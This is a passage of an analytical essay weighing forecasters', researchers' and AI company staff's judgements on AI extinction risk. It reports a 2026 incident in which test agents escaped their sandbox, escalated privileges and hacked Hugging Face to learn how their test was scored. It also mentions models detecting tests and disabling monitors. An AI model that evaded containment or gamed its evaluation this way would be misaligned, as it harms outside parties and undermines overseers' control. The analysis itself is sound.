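Some of the debate was about when advanced AI would arrive, but much of it was about whether harm from AI could escalate to human extinction. Doubters argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard logistically, and that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down millions of people in remote places. Others answered that it might use biological or nuclear weapons and would need to succeed only once. Few participants changed their minds after months of discussion. Some later blamed the format, which consisted of written comments on dozens of questions, often with long waits for a reply.

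The AI experts were not a sample of machine-learning researchers. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was worried about AI, wrote that he "didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning", though he met only some of the participants (Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes his account at length). Readers commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. People who stay for months of debate about existential risk are probably more worried about it than their colleagues. The gap between 3% and 0.38% is therefore mainly between people who study AI risk and people who forecast as a hobby or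 for a living.

The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score forecasts about extinction, so for questions about dates after 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would answer, a method called reciprocal scoring. It assumes that people who understand other forecasters' reasoning also tend to be accurate, which has some support for short-term questions. The participants who predicted others' answers best gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth (only five people) gave a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. Hadshar warns that the superforecasters' advantage came entirely from predicting one another's answers. They are a small social circle whose members have discussed forecasting for years, so they could have done better because they already knew how the others think.

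### What a wrong forecast costs

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, reports results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. It found that both groups had underestimated AI.

A common measure of a forecaster's accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and let p be the probability that the forecaster gave. Then:

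Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better, ranging from 0 for someone who was certain and right to 1 for someone who was certain and wrong. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. If you think an event has a 10% chance, your expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09, if you say 10%, and 0.10 if you round down to 0%.

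The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. It did, so applying the formula to the group figures gives:

- Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955
- Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Both scores are very poor, since lower is better. On a different set of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports an average of 0.081 for superforecasters. If AI had failed, the superforecasters would have scored 0.0005 and the experts 0.007, and both scores would have looked excellent.

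One bad score does not prove that a forecast was unreasonable, because events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. A pattern of surprises is better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the progress that occurred on benchmarks including MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages).

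| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the four surprises are closer to one large mistake about AI than to four separate ones, because faster-than-expected progress in language models would make all of them more likely.

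Although the experts did better on AI, superforecasters and experts answering on their own subjects were almost equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, especially the experts. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. They may have seen something about AI that the superforecasters missed, or they may just have been more optimistic about technology.

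Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of many people's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

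The institute had hoped to use accuracy on short-term questions to decide whose long-term forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. The short-term results gave no evidence that people with high estimates of AI risk were worse forecasters, as the reciprocal scores had suggested, or better ones.

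This is a weak test of judgement about AI because most of the 38 questions were about other things. Someone could score well by knowing about missile tests and carbon capture. A test using only AI questions would be more relevant, but we could learn very little about 169 people from four surprising outcomes with one common cause.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will show they were wrong.

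That may be right, but someone with sensible worries about AI would make the same forecasts. If AI systems become dangerous only when they can outwit their overseers, and that is decades away, a person can expect nothing unusual in 2024 and still expect disaster in 2070. The superforecasters won't get feedback on their forecasts for 2100 either.

### Forecasts since 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached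 33% within weeks of the survey, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

A reader's comment on the article suggests that the forecast missed by less than it seems to have. The test set had 15 problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Before GPT-5.2 appeared, the four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore added two problems to those that AI could already solve. The forecast was still too low, but one result on 15 problems shouldn't change anyone's view of experts much.

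The panel has also drawn criticism for a question about overall progress by 2030. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario is ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. There was no option for stagnation, so respondents may have taken substantial progress as the minimum.

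One of the institute's researchers replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. This is a fair defence of the question's logic, but the choice of scenarios may still have influenced the answers.

The other complaint was that the institute had reported expected votes as probabilities. The average expert thought 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario, and the institute at first described this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expert could expect that share of the votes while thinking rapid progress much less likely. An expert who gives it a 10% chance might think that 70% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario if it happens, and that 18% will choose it if it doesn't. She should then expect it to get about 23% of the votes (0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 18%). The institute corrected its wording in December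 2025. Neither complaint affects the panel's ordinary questions, such as the one about programming.

A third group did better. In the 2025 AI Digest survey, 421 people predicted where AI would be at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters put the chance of it leading to an extremely bad outcome above 10%. So they were much more worried than the typical machine-learning researcher.

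| | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
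| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. These forecasters had an easier task than the tournament's participants, since they were predicting only one year ahead and many knew that OpenAI's o3 model had already raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. Still, a forecast of no change would have been far off on every benchmark, and they correctly expected progress. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, so people who follow AI don't always underestimate how fast it will improve.

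The forecasters were less accurate about AI's effects on the world than about benchmarks. Revenue was nearly double their forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they predicted. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models on cybersecurity, 65% on a model's ability to act on its own, and 30% on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time. Three questions are too few to establish a lack of skill, but these were the questions most directly about danger, and the forecasters did not repeat their success on the benchmarks.

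### Capabilities, dates and danger

Predicting next year's benchmark scores, predicting when AI will match people at everything, and judging whether AI will be dangerous take different skills. Only the score predictions have a good enough record to test, and their accuracy has ranged from nearly exact to very poor, depending on who made them and how far ahead.

Someone who predicts benchmark scores well can still be wrong about when HLMI will arrive, because nobody knows which scores HLMI would require. Epoch AI gives the example of forecasters Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, who disagree about when advanced AI will arrive largely because they disagree about how informative benchmarks are. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 made forecasts for the year that were about as accurate as those of people who expected it later, which gives little reason to prefer either group's dates.

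Long-range forecasts have also changed too much for all of them to have been accurate. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for a fairly modest form of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It rose again for no obvious reason, then dropped sharply in 2022. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who built a detailed model based on the cost of computing power, moved her estimate for AI that could transform the world from about 2052 to 2040 in two years. It is sensible to revise a forecast in response to evidence, but a date that moves by more than a decade in two years could easily have to move again.

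Judging AI's danger requires estimates of what happens after advanced AI arrives. A record of short-term forecasts would still help if it tested the beliefs on which people disagree. In a study of 22 people, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together a group who gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 and sceptics who gave it 0.12%, and asked them to find questions with answers by 2030 that would change their minds. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said that the best of these questions would be expected to close only about one percentage point of a gap that started at roughly 25 points. The participants had spent 50 to 100 hours on the subject, and Karger thought they understood one another's arguments.

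The two groups hardly disagreed about capabilities. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. If a sceptic learned that she had underestimated progress and that such AI was certain to arrive, and nothing else changed, her estimate of the risk would rise only from 0.12% to about 0.13% (0.12% ÷ 0.9).

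Underestimating progress mattered more in the 2022 tournament, where some superforecasters doubted that advanced AI would arrive soon enough to cause extinction by 2100. In a survey afterwards, the institute asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. Most of the disagreement was therefore about goals, safeguards and escalation, on which nobody has a track record.

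Faster progress could make AI more dangerous by leaving less time to prepare. It could also make AI safer if the same advances help people check what AI systems are doing, as some of the tournament's teams argued. We can't tell from an unexpected gold medal in mathematics which effect is larger.

Some surprises about capabilities would be much more relevant. The sceptics in the smaller study said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if an independent body such as METR concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation without human help. They put the chance of that happening by 2030 at only about 1%. A model's ability to avoid deactivation directly affects whether safeguards would work, so an error here would be a better reason to doubt the sceptics' judgement of danger than repeated errors about mathematics.

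Waiting until 2100 won't settle which group was right. Suppose we now think the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% are equally likely to be the correct chance of extinction. If humanity survives the century, our confidence in the superforecasters' figure should rise from 50% to 50.7%.

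## What do the warnings from leading researchers and company staff show?

Some of the most celebrated AI researchers, and some employees of the richest AI companies, say that AI could kill everyone. Their warnings count against the simplest version of the incentive argument, because if incentives decided what people believe about AI, those with the most at stake in it would worry least. How much we can learn about the risk itself from their warnings depends on why they became worried.

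### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks, the technique behind nearly all of today's AI.

Hinton expected trouble from AI long before he campaigned about it. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker article by Raffi Khatchadourian, he predicted that human-level AI would come no sooner than 2070 and that governments would use it to terrorise people. Asked why he did the research anyway, he said that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He was working part-time for Google then. He left in 2023, aged 75, to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company. By then he no longer believed that AI smarter than people was at least 30 to 50 years away.

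Hinton's own research seems to have helped change his mind. According to a reader's comment on the forum post *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, he had been looking for a way to train neural networks that was closer to how brains learn, but concluded that backpropagation, the standard method, would work better than anything modelled on the brain. So his machine-learning work taught him about one part of the risk, when AI might overtake people, but not about what goals AI would have or whether anyone could control it.

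Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, had also thought that human-level AI was far off, and changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared. In a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he described how hard it is for researchers to accept that their life's work might do great harm. He thinks he experienced this motivated denial himself. His main employer was not a large technology company. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI, so he now has a professional interest in people taking the risk seriously.

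LeCun has not changed his mind. He has long argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build safe objectives into advanced systems. He also thinks today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. In September 2026 he was still calling them "not a viable path", according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He expects other routes to advanced AI to work eventually. He led AI research at Facebook, now Meta, from 2013 and left around the end of 2025 to start a company developing an alternative to language models.

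Incentives explain the three researchers' views less well than their employers suggest. LeCun, who was not worried, worked for Meta, while Bengio was at a university and Hinton had just left Google. But Hinton left Google because he was worried, so his independence can't explain his worry. LeCun kept his opinion when he left Meta, although his new company also stands to gain if language models are a dead end. Even without shares, Hinton and Bengio had a large stake in the work that had made them famous, yet both turned against its likely results.

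### Does being right about neural networks count?

The three pioneers backed neural networks when most of their colleagues preferred programs that followed explicit rules, and they persisted through a lean period from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s. According to the forum post, their views therefore deserve more weight than most other sources, but less than their fame would suggest. The resemblance to brains drew them to neural networks, but the networks probably succeed for a different reason, their ability to represent data in very many dimensions. A reader replied that brains may owe their abilities to the same thing, in which case the pioneers' hunch was a good one. Like almost everyone else, the pioneers also failed to foresee how fast AI would improve before 2023.

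A more basic problem is that they have much the same record and disagree. Whatever credit Hinton deserves for backing neural networks, LeCun deserves too. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that the risk is serious or negligible, and gives each pioneer a 70% chance of judging this correctly, independently of the others. Two of them say it is serious and one says it isn't. The listener's estimate should then be:

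0.7² × 0.3 / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.70

The figure is the same as it would have been after hearing from Hinton alone, because LeCun's view cancels out Bengio's. If Hinton and Bengio influenced each other, it should be lower still. The post mentions a friend of its author who was unconvinced by the case for concern until Hinton spoke up in May 2023. He would have had less reason to change his mind if he had considered LeCun's view as seriously.

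The researchers' track record is most relevant to the arrival of advanced AI, since they were right about what a learning method could do with enough data and computing power. It has little bearing on whether a company would act on a warning or how far a disaster would spread.

### Right for the wrong reasons

In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco to discuss GPT-2, an early language model that it thought people might misuse. Nicholas Carlini, who studies how to attack machine-learning systems, recalls in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (Carlini, 2025) that he went as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable.

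GPT-2 turned out to be harmless. Carlini now says that he was "right for the wrong reasons", because the model was too incompetent to do damage, and those who worried about its successors had a point that he had missed. If he had judged his reasoning by the result, as a researcher does after a training run, he would have become more confident in it despite the mistake.

Carlini's later worry is hard to attribute to selection. He was unconcerned while working at Google, became concerned over the next five years, and wrote his essay in the week between leaving Google and starting at Anthropic. He remained excited about the technology throughout. Most of the essay is about harms such as large-scale fraud, surveillance and job losses, and he treats extinction as a point further along the same spectrum. His speciality also gave him relevant experience, since researchers who attack AI systems learn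 more about safeguards than those who work on raising the systems' scores, and he had watched the field make far too little progress in a decade on defending models against attack.

### Who signed the employees' letter

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About a week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development.

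The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter does not mention extinction. Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague". Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this allowed people to sign without endorsing a particular view of the risk. For example, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan would be better than a panicked response to a crisis. The 1,100 signatures therefore don't show that every signatory considers the long-run risk high.

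Andrew Trask, whom Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures on the evening of 28 July with each company's employee count on LinkedIn.

| Company | Signatures | Employees | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These rates are rough because the employees include recruiters and sales staff, some of Google's signatories worked outside its AI laboratory, and many people may not have seen the letter by then. But the fivefold difference between Anthropic and Google is large enough to suggest that worried people are more common at some companies than at others.

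The signatories included people who develop AI as well as safety staff. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) on 28 July has 1,134 entries, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, the head of Anthropic's coding product, and at least five OpenAI employees with "pretraining" in their job titles. Pretraining is the first and most computationally demanding stage of building a language model, so these employees work on making AI more capable. The list also includes OpenAI's head of safety, Google's vice-president for AI safety and alignment, and Rohin Shah, one of the relative optimists whom AI Impacts interviewed in 2019. Many others gave no team, or only the title "Member of Technical Staff", so the list doesn't show what share of signatories did each kind of work.

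Signing the letter probably took little courage. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, Anthropic's chief executive signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Still, 267 of the 1,134 signatories kept their names off the public list, so some may have feared consequences from employers, colleagues or strangers.

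### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Jacob Coxon signed the letter in July and resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years working on AI capabilities, in pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts quoted by Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* (2026), he said that the people developing AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before the end of the decade.

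Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI, which he also accused of irresponsibility. That makes him a better witness than someone who warns about a competitor. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He was predicting what competition would make the company do, which is a judgement about organisations more than about neural networks.

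He also reported from his own work that models' awareness of being tested was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". If so, developers have less reason to trust good behaviour in a test, though a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour.

Two safety researchers at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes both and describes a 10% median from the 2022 AI Impacts survey as close to Hubinger's figure. But the survey question had no deadline and was not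 only about extinction, whereas Hubinger was talking about everyone dying within ten years. If that 10% risk recurred every decade, the total risk over a century would be 65%.

If Marks is right about seniority, the simple incentive argument is wrong about Anthropic, because senior employees usually have the most valuable shares. But his remark is an impression, and nobody has published a staff survey that would confirm it.

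### Why insiders might be worried

Company staff use models before the public does and see failures that never reach the news. This private evidence could justify some of their concern, particularly about how soon systems will become dangerous and how well safeguards work, but they could not learn much from it about extinction. Outsiders can't check this evidence unless companies share it, so a reader should give more weight to a specific observation, such as Coxon's remark about tests, than to an insider's general sense of dread.

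Senior staff at an AI company can be more worried than junior staff because worried people joined first, even if nobody has learned anything alarming on the job. The Los Angeles Times reports in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* that disagreement over AI's dangers was one reason a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic. Suppose a company's first 100 employees joined because they feared AI, and 80 of them are worried. The next 900 joined for the interesting work, and 270 of them are worried. If most senior staff come from the first group, concern will be more common among senior staff than junior staff. Asking new employees for their estimates of the risk on their first day and again a year later would help show whether the concern comes from who joins or from what they learn at work.

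The Los Angeles Times also reports the cynics' view that big AI companies stress the dangers to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. A related suspicion is that saying a product might end the world makes it sound more valuable. The companies have a motive to impress investors. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI at more than $1 trillion.

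Marketing is a better explanation for the companies' endorsement of the letter than for Coxon's actions. Rules that slowed every leading developer would help the leaders keep their positions, but Coxon gave up shares and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary. Hubinger told the public that his employer had no plan for its most important safety problem, which is hard to explain as marketing. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport responded by praising a call to boycott both companies' consumer products and suggesting that Congress might act next. According to Coxon, executives tend to sound calmer in public than in private, the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were marketing.

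Robert O'Callahan, a Google software engineer who signed the letter, says everyone he knows who signed it is sincere (O'Callahan's *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, 2026). This is some evidence against deceit but no evidence that they are right, since the securitisation managers who bought second homes in 2005 were presumably sincere too.

Worry can also spread from person to person. Hubinger and Marks were responding to Coxon, so their three warnings are not independent judgements. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, signed the letter because it would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. When people discover that their colleagues share a fear, some will admit what they already thought, and others will go along with the group. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why Coxon's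 warning had spread when so many earlier ones had not, but the warning's popularity does not show how accurate it is.

Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, thinks that building AI encourages exaggerated expectations. He told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that there is something "very seductive" about programming a computer and seeing it spring to life. People who have done what nobody had done before may then expect progress to continue without limit, even to catastrophe. If Lin is right, building AI can bias people towards fear as well as complacency.

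Incentives may have more influence on what insiders do than on what they believe about the danger. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that companies and countries have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down" even if humanity does not (The Indian Express, *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter*). Coxon said that people at Anthropic understood the risks but believed that no rival would act as responsibly, so they had to get there first. That belief may be true, but it is also very convenient for somebody who wants to keep the job, and Coxon told Axios that it sometimes rested on "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. People can therefore engage in motivated reasoning even at a company where everyone admits that the product is dangerous.

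### The critics' case

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could show them to be wrong. Hubinger's estimate doesn't meet this standard. If humanity is still here in 2036, that won't refute him, because he presumably thought survival more likely than not. The problem is worse for Nate Soares's claim that the details don't matter because a superintelligence would find methods beyond human imagination, since no failure of a particular method could count against it.

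Parts of the case are easier to test, such as whether models break rules to get a high score, whether monitors catch them, and whether models behave differently when they detect a test. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to distrust a precise-looking percentage, but it does not make these questions unscientific.

Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, disputes that AI could easily kill everyone with a virus. He compares making a virus to building with Lego without instructions. The temperature, the order and the surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin it. If a design were enough, he says, developing drugs would be easy. Blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but law enforcement and control of supplies have kept such weapons rare.

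Unlike most participants in this debate, Xing has training relevant to both AI and biology, and he is right that a clever design is far from a weapon. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that an AI system might trick a person into doing the laboratory work. That addresses the AI's lack of hands but not the difficulty of the work. Repeated attempts could matter more. If each had a 5% chance of working, 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success, although a failed attempt might alert the authorities and make the next one harder. Xing's argument is also only about killing people, so it doesn't rule out other ways humanity might permanently lose control.

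Khlaaf makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, whose control systems are cut off from the public internet. She notes that somebody had to carry Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear facilities, inside on a USB drive. The example shows that isolation makes an attack harder, but that a determined attacker can sometimes get around it with human help. Lin adds that very few AI people know anything about nuclear weapons, which is a fair reason to discount their confidence on this subject.

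In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026), the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that AI systems have improved parts of their own software and training, but says this is far from self-sustaining improvement without people. He compares it with biology, where researchers can make many components of a cell but can't assemble a living one. If he is right, the acceleration that worried the letter's signatories may not come soon. But systems that cannot redesign themselves could still cause serious harm, as OpenAI's agents had just shown.

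### What the attack on Hugging Face taught engineers

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, using versions that were less likely than usual to refuse. According to OpenAI's account, reported by The Decoder, the agents found an unknown flaw in a server inside the test environment, gained extra privileges, and reached a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in. In its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers.

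This was reward hacking with real victims. It gave engineers direct evidence about goals, because nobody had asked the agents to attack an outside company. It also taught them about safeguards, because the test environment failed to contain the agents and, according to OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report*, the company did not discover until 20 July that the agents were probably responsible. That was four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in and a week after the attack ended.

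Newport warns against drawing conclusions about AI in general from the attack. The agents involved had hacking tools, weakened restrictions and long periods without supervision. By contrast, OpenAI had reviewed tens of millions of records from ordinary coding agents and found no highly serious incidents. He thinks companies should stop making the dangerous kind more powerful. His distinction usefully narrows what the attack can show about the products most people use. But companies have chosen to build such dangerous agents, so the risk still depends on their conduct.

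The attack changed some informed opinions. Mowshowitz had thought it was too early to force companies to slow down, but afterwards wrote that OpenAI in particular might need to halt and fix severe alignment problems. Coxon thought the attack had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to limit their pace, according to the posts translated in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. In September Paul Christiano, another of the 2019 optimists, said he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). The attack was a warning on a survivable scale, but it was not clearly the small treacherous turn that Christiano had said would worry him more, because under METR's explanation the agents need not have been hiding their goals beforehand.

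The aftermath also tested whether companies would stop with competitors close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks and covered training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). On 28 August OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model, Nolan reports. In late September it paused training of its latest models again after further incidents, according to the Associated Press. Companies will evidently accept some delay after a public failure, but the pauses do not show that they would accept a long delay or stop because of a danger that only their own staff had noticed.

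Daily work can therefore teach machine-learning researchers something about long-run risk. Some engineers now watch models detect tests, exploit scoring systems and get past barriers, and they can learn which defences fail. This experience is still thin by Kahneman and Klein's standard, because serious incidents are few and engineers get no feedback from failures they don't detect. They have had no feedback on whether loss of control would lead to extinction. Most of the profession lacks even this experience, which belongs mainly to people who train and test the most capable systems at a few companies. A university researcher who improves image classifiers, for example, learned about the Hugging Face attack by reading about it, much as the public did.

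## Whose judgement should count on which question?

If most machine-learning researchers have never dealt with a dangerous failure, perhaps legislators should listen to other experts, though these have weaknesses too, including some that critics find in machine-learning researchers. AI safety researchers have studied the arguments, superforecasters have records of accurate predictions, economists know how institutions fail, and security engineers know how defences fail.

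### Safety researchers

AI safety researchers know the case for concern better than anyone, and their experiments provide much of the evidence on what goals AI systems acquire in training. Their overall estimates of the risk are harder to trust because people who find the arguments weak usually work on something else.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports interviews with 17 safety experts. McLean acknowledges a selection problem, since all of them already accepted to some extent that AI might be an existential risk. They still disagreed more than McLean had expected. Seven broadly accepted the standard story, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, though, so the interviews may make the field look more divided than it is. Asked what mistakes the field had made, interviewees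 commonly said that it relied too much on theory, was too insular and had too little independent thought.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, much of the AI safety field's money comes from a few donors with ties to effective altruism. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the criticism a little more credible. Researchers cluster in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where many work, live and socialise together, and they often publish on their own forums without peer review. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual machine-learning venues, one answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me."

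Researchers quoted in Transformer worry about studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals. They compare this work to the ape language research of fifty years ago, which suffered from confirmation bias. A small group of people who expect AI to go rogue could easily read too much into an odd transcript.

The field's isolation is partly excusable because most academics dismissed alignment as fringe until quite recently, which left few outsiders to review its work. Peer review also takes about three months at even the fastest conferences, and some overworked reviewers have ChatGPT do it for them. Commercial pressure can also bias published work towards AI's benefits. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

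As with company insiders, specific observations deserve more weight than overall estimates. If a researcher reports that a model disabled its monitor in 30 of 100 test runs, a sceptic with access to the model can repeat the test, so the researcher's friends and funders hardly matter. They matter much more if the same researcher says there is a 30% chance of extinction, because nobody can check that estimate by repeating a test.

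### Superforecasters

Unlike most experts, superforecasters have had their predictions scored many times. But Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues note in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that most evidence on this sort of forecasting concerns geopolitical events up to two years ahead. In one large forecasting project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. They also cite a study in which experts beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on at least some types of question. Those forecasts were much less accurate than forecasts over two years, and a forecast about 2100 has to cover three times as many years.

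Good forecasters usually start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. This makes them less likely to be swayed by an exciting story, but they have to decide what counts as similar. New technologies have never wiped out humanity, which suggests that the risk from AI is tiny. But the arrival of humans wiped out large mammals on most continents, which suggests that a more intelligent newcomer is very dangerous. Being good at forecasting elections and wars doesn't show that someone can pick the right comparison. Among the AI predictions that could be checked, superforecasters underestimated progress by even more than the experts in the same tournament.

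### What eight weeks of argument changed

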